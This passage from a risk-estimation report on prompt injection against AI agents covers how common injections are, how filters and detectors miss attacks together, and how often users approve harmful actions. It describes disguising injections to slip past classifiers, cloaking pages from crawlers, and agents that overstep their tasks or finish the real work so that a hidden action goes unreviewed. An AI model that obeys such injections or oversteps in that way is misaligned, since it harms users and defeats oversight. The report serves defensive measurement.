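GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 80% is a poor guide to current models. The retrieval results may stay relevant for longer, because the embedding model rather than GPT-4o does the ranking. On the financial questions, all eight embedding models that Chang and colleagues tested ranked the optimised text in the top five for at least 90% of queries, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

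### How many web pages carry injections

Researchers have searched large archives of pages to estimate q for the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand because many came from articles about prompt injection. They report about 15,300 real injections on 11,700 pages.

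Dividing the first of these figures by 1.2 billion gives 13 per million, which is too high as a rate per web page, although Nakibly and Babo (2026) quote it as one in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. Some pages hold several injections, and the total includes pages that Khodayari and colleagues found by searching two other services, Censys and Shodan, for the telltale phrases. Common Crawl alone contained 9,676 affected pages, or 8 per million, so an agent that read crawled pages at random would meet one about every 124,000 pages.

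Those 9,676 pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. In the full set, one template, containing a request for a story, accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts. Most agents will never visit any of these sites, but an agent whose work takes it to one may encounter the same injection on many pages. The average of 8 per million is therefore a poor estimate of exposure for either kind of agent.

The injections also had very different purposes. Some had more than one, so the counts below overlap.

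| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators placed 78% of the injections themselves, often to keep AI companies from using their content. The disruption category includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, such as deleting files. Together with the 13 attempts at data theft, these make up about 1% of the total. If the same share applies to Common Crawl, roughly one page in ten million contains one of these serious attacks, and that figure includes some obvious jokes.

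A hostile page exposes the model to an injection only if the agent's software passes on the part that contains it. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. These injections don't reach an agent that receives only the page's text. An analyst should therefore count only the injections that the agent's software would pass to the model.

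Khodayari and colleagues tested the effect of these reading methods by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. On plain text, small models followed the injection in 8% of runs, and the other groups of models did so in 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's HTML code and 0.2% for the full server response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the drop partly to clues in the code that the text was hidden. The rate also fell because the full response was often too long for the model, and 26% of those runs ended in an error.

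These percentages are imperfect estimates of the compliance term in the formula. Plain text leaves out the headers, so a model that received it would not have seen an injection placed there. The true compliance rate given exposure may therefore be higher than 8%. But a summary in the wrong style counted as compliance, and nobody tested whether the models would have taken a harmful action.

### What the trend shows

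Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI agents away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious injections were mostly crude, and Google saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a report published the same week by the security company Forcepoint, which also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggested that attackers were sharing tools.

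Google's most quoted result is that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year. But Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and the percentage alone doesn't give a value for q. The rise does suggest that an analyst who uses the October 2025 figures for an estimate in late 2026 should adjust them upwards, though nobody has measured by how much.

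### Why a crawl differs from what agents read

A crawl counts every page equally, however many people visit it. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. The crawl rate therefore probably overstates how often an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter an injection, but job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even among some of the more popular domains.

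Crawls also miss most content behind a login, including social media, private email and shared company documents, where many agents do most of their work. For these agents, the rate of malicious content found in a crawl could be too high or too low, and a larger crawl would not show which.

Phrase searches undercount attacks because they miss those in unfamiliar wording or other languages. They can also miss text that a page's code assembles only after the page loads, because that text isn't in the stored source. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review adverts, and some of the attempts were assembled this way. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed ad-review system. A site can also send a clean page to the crawler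 and show the injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents.

An analyst can correct for some of these errors. Removing harmless injections lowers the estimate by a known amount, and an agent's browsing log shows how much of its reading comes from popular sites. Nobody knows how many injections the searches missed, so the analyst should treat the crawl rate as a lower limit on the share of crawled pages that carry an injection of any kind.

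### Attackers choose their channels and targets

Injections are far more common where the writer expects a machine to read the text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text meant to influence AI screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of that text contained no instructions, only material such as invisible lists of skills, so phrase searches like those used on the web would miss most of it. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 résumés contained explicit hidden instructions, the only kind of hidden text that meets this report's definition of prompt injection. That could still be more than 100 times the rate for web pages.

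Nakibly and Babo studied GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. Many projects there now use agents to sort new bug reports, which anyone with an account can submit. The researchers first tried a phrase search on one month of posts, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms. They instead searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, of which 43 were attacks and two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents.

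| Channel | Items examined | Text aimed at AI, per million items | Narrower count, per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 8 | About 0.1 (commands or data theft) |
| GitHub posts (Nakibly and Babo) | 142.7 million | 16 | 0.3 (attacks on someone else's agent) |
| Résumés (Zhang and colleagues) | 196,682 | About 10,000 | Under 1,000 (explicit instructions) |

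The three studies' definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, and none of the studies covers email. But rates differ so much between channels that an overall average would be useless. As with the benchmark surfaces in the last section, the analyst should weight each channel's rate by its share of what the agent reads.

A recruitment agent that read 10,000 random web pages and 100 résumés would encounter, on average, about 0.08 injections in the pages and up to 0.1 in the résumés, although résumés are only about 1% of the documents.

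Averages can mislead even within one channel. The 43 GitHub attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million posts, but 24 of them addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first.

Google's Gemini CLI, a popular coding agent, received four of the attacks. GitHub numbers a project's posts in order, and the first attack was number 21,573, in March 2026. The other three came within the next 7,328 posts, a rate of about one in 2,400, or more than 1,000 times the GitHub average. This comparison overstates the risk for a typical prominent project, because it uses a project that attackers had already chosen. Even so, maintainers of a prominent project would seriously underestimate their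 risk if they relied on the average, while maintainers of an obscure project would overestimate theirs by a smaller margin.

The best evidence for q is a large sample of what the agent has read, because that sample already reflects its sites, its logins and the attackers interested in it. If an operator checks 10,000 randomly chosen items and finds no injections, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is 37 times the crawl rate. Ruling out a rate above 8 per million would take about 370,000 items without a single injection. Both calculations assume that the checkers recognise every injection they see. Missed injections also limit the filters between delivery and the model.

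## Filters, and why their effects do not simply multiply

Filters remove some of the hostile content that an agent fetches before it reaches the model. In the formula, f is the probability that a delivered attack gets past the filters. A filter's recall is the share of real attacks it detects, and its miss rate is one minus recall. For a single filter, f equals the miss rate, so a filter with 90% recall has an f of 0.1.

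Filters also flag harmless items, and the share of harmless items they flag is the false-alarm rate. Most filters give each item a score and block everything above a threshold that the operator picks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless items, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Many agents have several defences, and multiplying their failure rates can give a very inaccurate estimate of their combined failure rate. In the contest described below, the product is about four times too high for one pair of stages and about thirty times too low for a set of four detectors.

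### Four kinds of defence

A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It is quick and takes little compute, but its output depends mostly on wording. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with instructions to check each incoming item for injections. This takes more compute, but the verdict can reflect whether a request makes sense in context.

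Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One such detector, TaskTracker, compares the activations from before and after the model reads an email and looks for a shift that suggests the model has taken on a new task.

The fourth defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text instead of blocking it. It puts the emails between delimiters, replaces the spaces in them with a random string, and tells the model not to obey anything in that format. Marking lowers the compliance rate, c, and leaves f unchanged. An analyst who treats marking as a filter and also uses a compliance rate measured with marking on counts its benefit twice.

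### The LLMail-Inject contest

Most benchmarks skip the filters. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) included them in a public contest where 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to a particular address, although its user had asked only for a summary or an answer to a question. An attack succeeded if the email reached the model, the defence did not flag it, and the assistant called its send tool with the right address and content.

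The contest had four levels. In level 1, the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which was the attacker's. Level 2 used the ten latest. In level 3, the user asked about a project and a search picked the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email had to rank among them. Level 4 worked the same way, but the attack also required the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker.

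Participants could attack two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, at each of the four levels. Each model had five possible defences: Prompt Shield (a Microsoft text classifier), TaskTracker, spotlighting, a model acting as judge, or all four together. That makes 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 set-ups.

The rules helped the attackers. They knew which defence they faced and how it worked, they learned which stages each email had passed, and they weren't penalised for failing. But they couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its tool.

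Phase 1 ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants. The organisers then strengthened the defences and added a blocklist against successful phase 1 attacks and paraphrases of them. Phase 2 ran in March and April 2025 with 24 set-ups and added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions.

### The filters caught the more potent attacks

In phase 1, about 362,000 of roughly 371,000 submissions reached the model's context or would have reached it without a filter. The defences flagged about half of those 362,000. The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with the flagged emails, which shows what would have happened without the filter.

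| Phase 1 outcome | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the send tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

(The two groups add up to slightly more than 362,000 because the counts are rounded.) The 3,000 emails at the bottom of the "undetected" column are the contest's real successes. They make up less than 1% of all submissions and 1.7% of the undetected emails. Among the detected emails, 11.7% would have succeeded, a rate about seven times as high as among the undetected ones.

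Suppose one team had tested only the filters and another only the model. The first team would have found that 50% of the emails got past the filters. The second would have found that the model carried out the attack for 24,400 of the 362,000 emails, or 6.7%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 3.4%, or about 12,000 emails, but the actual rate was 0.8%.

The filters missed half of all the emails but only 12% of those that would have worked (3,000 out of 24,400). Multiplying 12% by 6.7% gives the correct 0.8%. An analyst can therefore measure either compliance on the attacks that get past the filters, as the formula requires, or the filters' miss rate on the attacks that the model would obey.

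The size of the gap is uncertain because the counts pool 40 different set-ups. Set-ups with only spotlighting had no detector, so the software recorded every email sent to them as undetected. Many of those emails had almost no chance of succeeding, because Phi-3 with spotlighting nearly always failed to carry out the attack when it had more than two emails to read. If a fifth of the emails went to these set-ups and all of them failed, removing them would raise the success rate among undetected emails from 1.7% to 2.8%.

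Some submissions were harmless emails that participants sent to see how the defences reacted. An automatic labeller found no attack in 9,452 of the 169,598 distinct phase 1 emails, and its result was uncertain for another 23,911. The harmless emails would mostly count as undetected failures.

These two problems could explain the whole gap only if about 86% of the undetected emails were probes or spotlighting failures, which seems unlikely. Abdelnabi and colleagues also split the counts by level and model, and found that the assistant still called its tool more often for detected emails. They did not publish the same split for each defence. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but the factor of four remains uncertain.

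### The detectors missed the same attacks

After the contest, the organisers reran their detectors on the 25,323 distinct phase 1 emails that had made the assistant call its send tool. The text classifier missed 39.6% of them. TaskTracker missed 23.9% when it read the activations of Phi-3 and 11.9% with a newer model, Phi-4. The judge missed 0.6%.

If the four detectors failed independently, the share that all of them missed would be:

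0.396 × 0.239 × 0.119 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00007

That is about two emails out of 25,323. In fact all four missed about 0.2%, or roughly 50 emails. This is about 30 times as many, though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 40 because the published rates are rounded. The results for smaller combinations show how the error builds up.

| Detectors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, measured | Ratio |
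|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 |
| Classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Both TaskTrackers | 2.8% | 7.3% | 2.6 |
| Classifier, both TaskTrackers | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% | 30 |

The two versions of TaskTracker overlap more with each other than with the text classifier, as expected of detectors that work the same way. Adding the Phi-3 version to the other three detectors left their combined recall at 99.8%, although it catches three in four attacks on its own.

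Assuming independence can therefore make an estimate too high or too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two defences that face the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ assumes that ρ is zero. In phase 1, the correlation between the filter missing an email and the model carrying out the attack was about −0.2, so the product was too high. For the two TaskTrackers, the correlation was about +0.3, so the product was too low. A later section gives bounds for cases where nobody has measured ρ.

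### Why evasion can cost an attack its potency

A blunt instruction is easy for a model to follow but also easy for a filter to recognise. An attacker who disguises it as ordinary business mail may get it past the filter, but the model is then more likely to treat it as ordinary mail too. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret their counts as reflecting this trade-off.

The trade-off does not always appear, because it depends on how attackers write their emails. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly released text classifiers on a fixed research collection of injections and ran the injections against two small open models. The attacks that the classifiers missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. Nobody had written the attacks to get past those classifiers, so there was no reason for the missed ones to be weaker.

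Biswas then had an automatic rewriter turn the injections into innocuous prose. The classifiers missed nearly all of the new versions, and some of these still worked on the models. A well-disguised attack can therefore keep at least some of its potency. An analyst who divides every estimate by four because of the contest results assumes that future attackers will be no better at disguising effective attacks than the contestants of early 2025. Without data on the particular filter and model, leaving the product unchanged is more cautious.

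Newer models might also change the relationship. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on models released later, GPT-5 mini obeyed 47% of them and GPT-5, with a high reasoning setting, obeyed about 23%. They did not report whether the attacks that fooled these models were also the ones the filters caught.

### Why several filters fail together

If some attacks are harder to recognise than others, detectors will tend to miss the same ones even if their designers never shared code or data. Detectors that work in similar ways may also share specific blind spots. The cause of an overlap matters because adding a different kind of detector helps with shared blind spots but does much less about attacks that are hard for every detector to recognise.

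*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared similar and dissimilar defences. These defences checked an agent's proposed actions rather than incoming text, so they belong to a later stage than the email filters, but the question about overlap is the same. The test had 560 actions that a defence ought to block.

| Pair of defences | Separate miss rates | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
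|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge added much less protection than its own miss rate would imply, and choosing a judge from another company made little difference. The rules, a list of 174 text patterns, added nearly as much protection as their miss rate would imply. But Yang concludes that the data, which include only seven joint misses, do not establish that the rules and the judge miss attacks independently.

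The rules also did far worse on a separate set of unfamiliar actions, mostly involving cloud systems, where they missed 53% of what they should have blocked. An attacker who knew the patterns could avoid all of them, but Yang's test had no such attacker. The cause of the overlap between judges is also unclear, as Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of it to the difficulty of the cases, depending on the method.

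*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for combining defences that work in different ways. A stack of defences that all relied on a model still leaked secrets in a test of 5,000 attacks, though the leaks were less severe than with any one of them alone. A fixed filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

Difficulty seems to be the larger cause in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of jailbreaks (attacks by the user) on older open models. They tested safeguards such as a classifier, detectors of internal activations and a warning in the prompt. Controlling for how easily each harmful request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. This figure excludes the strongest safeguard, which blocked nearly everything.

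Alotaibi and Ahmed also show that accounting for the overlap may not be enough. They attacked six safeguards one at a time and found that 47% of the harmful requests could beat every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through. The attacker had adapted to the whole stack, and some safeguards changed the text that later ones received.

Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given only 14%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own resistance, so the product counts that resistance six times. It is easy to make the same mistake by multiplying a model's published ASR with defence A by its published ASR with defence B.

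### Recall changes when the attacks change

Phase 2 of LLMail-Inject gives a second set of miss rates, measured on 3,688 distinct emails that made the assistant call its send tool.

| Detector | Missed in phase 1 | Missed in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 39.6% | 57.5% |
| Text classifier, second version | 32.2% | 51.3% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3.5) | 5.1% | 0.9% |
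| TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Model acting as judge | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The judge's miss rate rose almost sixfold, and it lost first place to a version of TaskTracker that had missed twenty times as many attacks as the judge in phase 1. An analyst choosing between them from the phase 1 results would have picked the one that did worse on the next set of attacks. The organisers changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the models behind TaskTracker and the treatment of incoming text at the same time, so the results don't show which change led attackers to write emails that the judge missed more often.

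No phase 2 submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on. This is good evidence that the combined system worked against these participants over five weeks, but success also depends on how many attempts attackers make, which a later section covers.

Biswas found much larger variation without changing the classifiers. He set each classifier's threshold to give about 1% false alarms on a standard set of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the type of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. All three classifiers were poor at detecting injections that changed the model's behaviour without sounding harmful, such as an instruction to translate the output into another language.

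Lowering the threshold would have helped little, because the classifiers gave the missed attacks, on average, less than about a 1% probability of being attacks. For the same reason, an operator who sends borderline cases to a human reviewer would send very few of these attacks. An analyst should base the estimate on recall for recent attacks of the kind the agent is likely to face, and should widen the range considerably if the only recall figure comes from a general benchmark.

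### What false alarms do to the estimate

Ordinary work emails are full of instructions, such as "please send the report", so they are hard to tell apart from injections addressed to the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 emails from the Enron collection. The text classifier flagged none, the two TaskTrackers flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. In total, 10.0% of the emails were flagged by at least one detector.

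If the false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be 14%:

1 − (1 × 0.96 × 0.943 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The detectors flagged many of the same harmless emails, so this overlap helps the operator.

Even so, a 10% false-positive rate is too high for most offices, as the organisers acknowledge. Someone who receives 100 emails a day would have ten flagged. If one email in 10,000 were hostile, the detectors would flag about 1,000 harmless emails for every attack they caught. Few people would keep checking them. An operator would probably raise the thresholds or switch off a detector, and recall would fall. The 99.8% recall from the contest is therefore a poor input to an estimate for a working office, unless the office runs all four detectors at the same thresholds.

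Stacking safeguards can also produce more false alarms than the separate tests suggest. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless requests, the model refused 60 of them under at least one safeguard. With all seven together, the system refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused under any single safeguard. The requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

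### Which defence stopped the attack

A single attack success rate doesn't show whether attacks failed because the model refused or because something else blocked them. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) separates four outcomes: the model refuses, the model carries out part of the attack, the agent's software blocks the attack after the model has gone along with it (interception), or the attack succeeds (penetration).

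*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) applied this split to 1,200 trials in which one agent asked another to install a tool that would steal a file. The model refused in 50.8% of trials and partly complied in 1.4%. The software intercepted the attack in 19.5%, and the attack succeeded in 28.3%. An operator who saw only the success rate would not know that loosening the software's restrictions could raise it to nearly 48%.

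Han also tested marking messages with labels. The strong label warned the model that the message came from an untrusted agent, while the weak label only named the channel it came through. The results for Claude Code, a coding agent, come from 100 trials per condition with five models.

| | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model did not fully refuse | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| Attack succeeded | 68% | 32% | 2% |

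Without a label, 92% of the attacks that got past the model's refusal succeeded (68 out of 74). If that rate had stayed the same under the strong label, the overall success rate would have been 12%, six times the actual 2%. The label is supposed to affect only the model's judgement, but it also changed which attacks were left for the software to stop, possibly because the five models responded to it differently. Han ran the unlabelled trials at a different time, and two successes are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

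The benefit of a label also depends on what else the model reads. In Han's *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), an attacker had already installed a malicious tool that posed as a routine system check. A label telling the agent to inspect the tool's code before using it reduced the share of trials in which the agent ran the tool from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the attacker also planted a memory that the user had approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%.

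The label also had a drawback. When the tool was harmless, the label reduced how often agents used it, from 92.8% of trials to 51.7%. The agents still completed 96.7% of their tasks, compared with 98.9% without the label, because they usually found another way to get the information.

The agents' software intercepted no attacks in the 900 trials with the malicious tool and different combinations of labels and memories. In Han's earlier experiment, it had stopped about two in five of the attacks that the model didn't refuse. An interception rate from one set-up is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another with different tools and permissions.

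## User behaviour, permissions and the completion of harm

After a model obeys a hostile instruction, the attack can cause harm only if the agent has the access the action needs and the software or the user lets the action run. The formula's permission probability, p, covers both conditions. The action must then do real damage before anyone stops or undoes it, which the formula represents as h.

User behaviour affects both terms. For p, an analyst can write:

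p = a × [u + (1 − u) × v]

Here a is the probability that the agent has the access, u is the share of harmful actions the agent runs without asking for approval, and v is the probability that users approve a harmful action when the agent does ask. Suppose every agent has access, a quarter of harmful actions run without a request for approval, and users approve 86% of the harmful requests they see. Then p is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86, or about 90%, so the approval step stops only about one attack in ten. These values of u and v are close to published figures for one coding agent.

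### What the agent can reach

An email assistant that cannot send mail cannot forward documents, even if an attacker has misled it, so *a* is zero for that goal. The attacker may still have other goals. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a recruitment agent that read a CV with a hidden note and ranked the candidates wrongly. This harm can occur even if the agent has no power to act, because the manager who trusts the ranking completes it. An analyst therefore needs a separate value of *a* for each kind of harm.

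Permission checks also miss actions that take another route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them each type of control would check. Five paths escape every type except controls in the operating system's kernel. One of the five is a background process that keeps running after the command that started it has finished. A user can approve the command, but without kernel controls nothing checks what the process does later. The paper reports running only four of the 15 paths, including just one of these five, so most of this result rests on analysis. It is still a good reason not to set u to zero because a vendor promises that its product will ask before every action.

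### Tasks that open a risky channel

Users also influence exposure through the tasks they choose. An agent that tidies local files reads less text from strangers than one that answers customer email. Usage data rarely show this difference. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 998,481 tool calls by field of work and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half. But the field alone doesn't show how many calls brought in outside text.

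*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives an indirect measure from a survey that asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Access to the internet, external services and connected tools ranked highest, with 36% saying they often approved it this way. Reading passwords and other sensitive files ranked lowest, at 21%. The developers were therefore least careful with the permission most likely to bring in text written by outsiders. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. An operator with logs can get a better measure by counting the tasks in which the agent read something an outsider could have written.

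The wording of a user's request also affects whether an agent should follow instructions in an email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) pairs the same emails with requests that permit only reading and requests that authorise action. An assistant that follows the emailed instructions is wrong in every case when the user permitted only reading, but right in nearly every case when the user authorised action. Users who tell an agent to "deal with" their inbox give it less reason to refuse a stranger's instruction.

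### Actions that run without asking

The best data on u come from Anthropic's Claude Code. In early 2026, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

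The 25% figure is a share of sessions. If experienced users also run longer sessions, as seems likely, the share of actions that run unchecked is higher.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. For these sessions, the analyst should replace v with the classifier's miss rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a miss rate of 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The second figure has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

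Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The ratio of these rates suggests that the review let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, provided it didn't also change how the model behaved. The test provides little evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permissions bypassed.

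### Harmful requests that users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to do something. An earlier figure was 93%. Using 97% as v would be a mistake because most requests are harmless, so the rate would be high even if users caught every attack. Measuring v requires showing people requests that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether users catch dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But a real attacker would probably choose a less obvious command.

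Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The agent overstepped without an attacker's involvement. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones, but the rate varied greatly by action. While 88% let the agent phone the airport, only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

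In a third study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each. With an ordinary permission prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

| Study | Harmful requests shown to each person | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 out of 12 | 55.0% |
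| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 out of 18 | 40.3% |

People seem to approve harmful requests far more often when such requests are rare, although the studies also differ in their participants and in how obvious the harm was. Harmful requests are much rarer in real use than in any of these experiments, so 86% is a more realistic starting value for v than 40% or 55%, at least for coding agents.

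There is less evidence on people who watch an agent use a browser. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on websites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. The designs were meant to trick human visitors, so the study cannot provide a value of v for injections.

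*VPI-Bench* (2025) tests injections that appear on the screen of a computer-use agent, but it assumes that nobody is watching. As the paper acknowledges, a real user might see the malicious message or pop-up and step in, so its success rates apply to unattended agents.

### Why an approval step may stop little

Habit partly explains why users approve dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people do object when they have something substantial to judge.

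Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might make them both more likely to hear of problems and more careless about approvals. Even among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

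Asking users for permission less often may not solve the problem. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they still approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were shown. That rate is a little inflated, because participants who chose "never" for a type of action were no longer asked about it, so the answers came from more permissive people. Even so, the group blocked fewer excessive actions overall than participants who had to decide on every request.

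Many prompts also give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A short command that runs a script may look routine, yet approving it authorises everything inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to user review. Automatic approval contributed to 80 cases and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. These counts show ways that approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because nobody knows how many harmful requests users refused.

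Even a clear description of an agent's next action can leave out the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary. Approving the request also appears to finish the user's task. A compromised agent can complete the legitimate work as well, as some did in Wang's experiments, so the result gives the user no reason to review what the agent did.

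These failures affect how to interpret tests of automated gates. Zhao and colleagues added a defence to their live OpenClaw agent that either blocked suspicious actions or passed them to a person. It intercepted every attack that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, and interrupted only 1% of 899 harmless tool calls. But "intercepted" includes actions sent for human review. If half of the intercepted attacks went to review, and the reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, about 43% of the attacks would still succeed.

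### Prompts that help

Hossain and colleagues compared four permission prompts, each with 20 volunteers who judged 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests between them.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
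| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoice file, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two versions.

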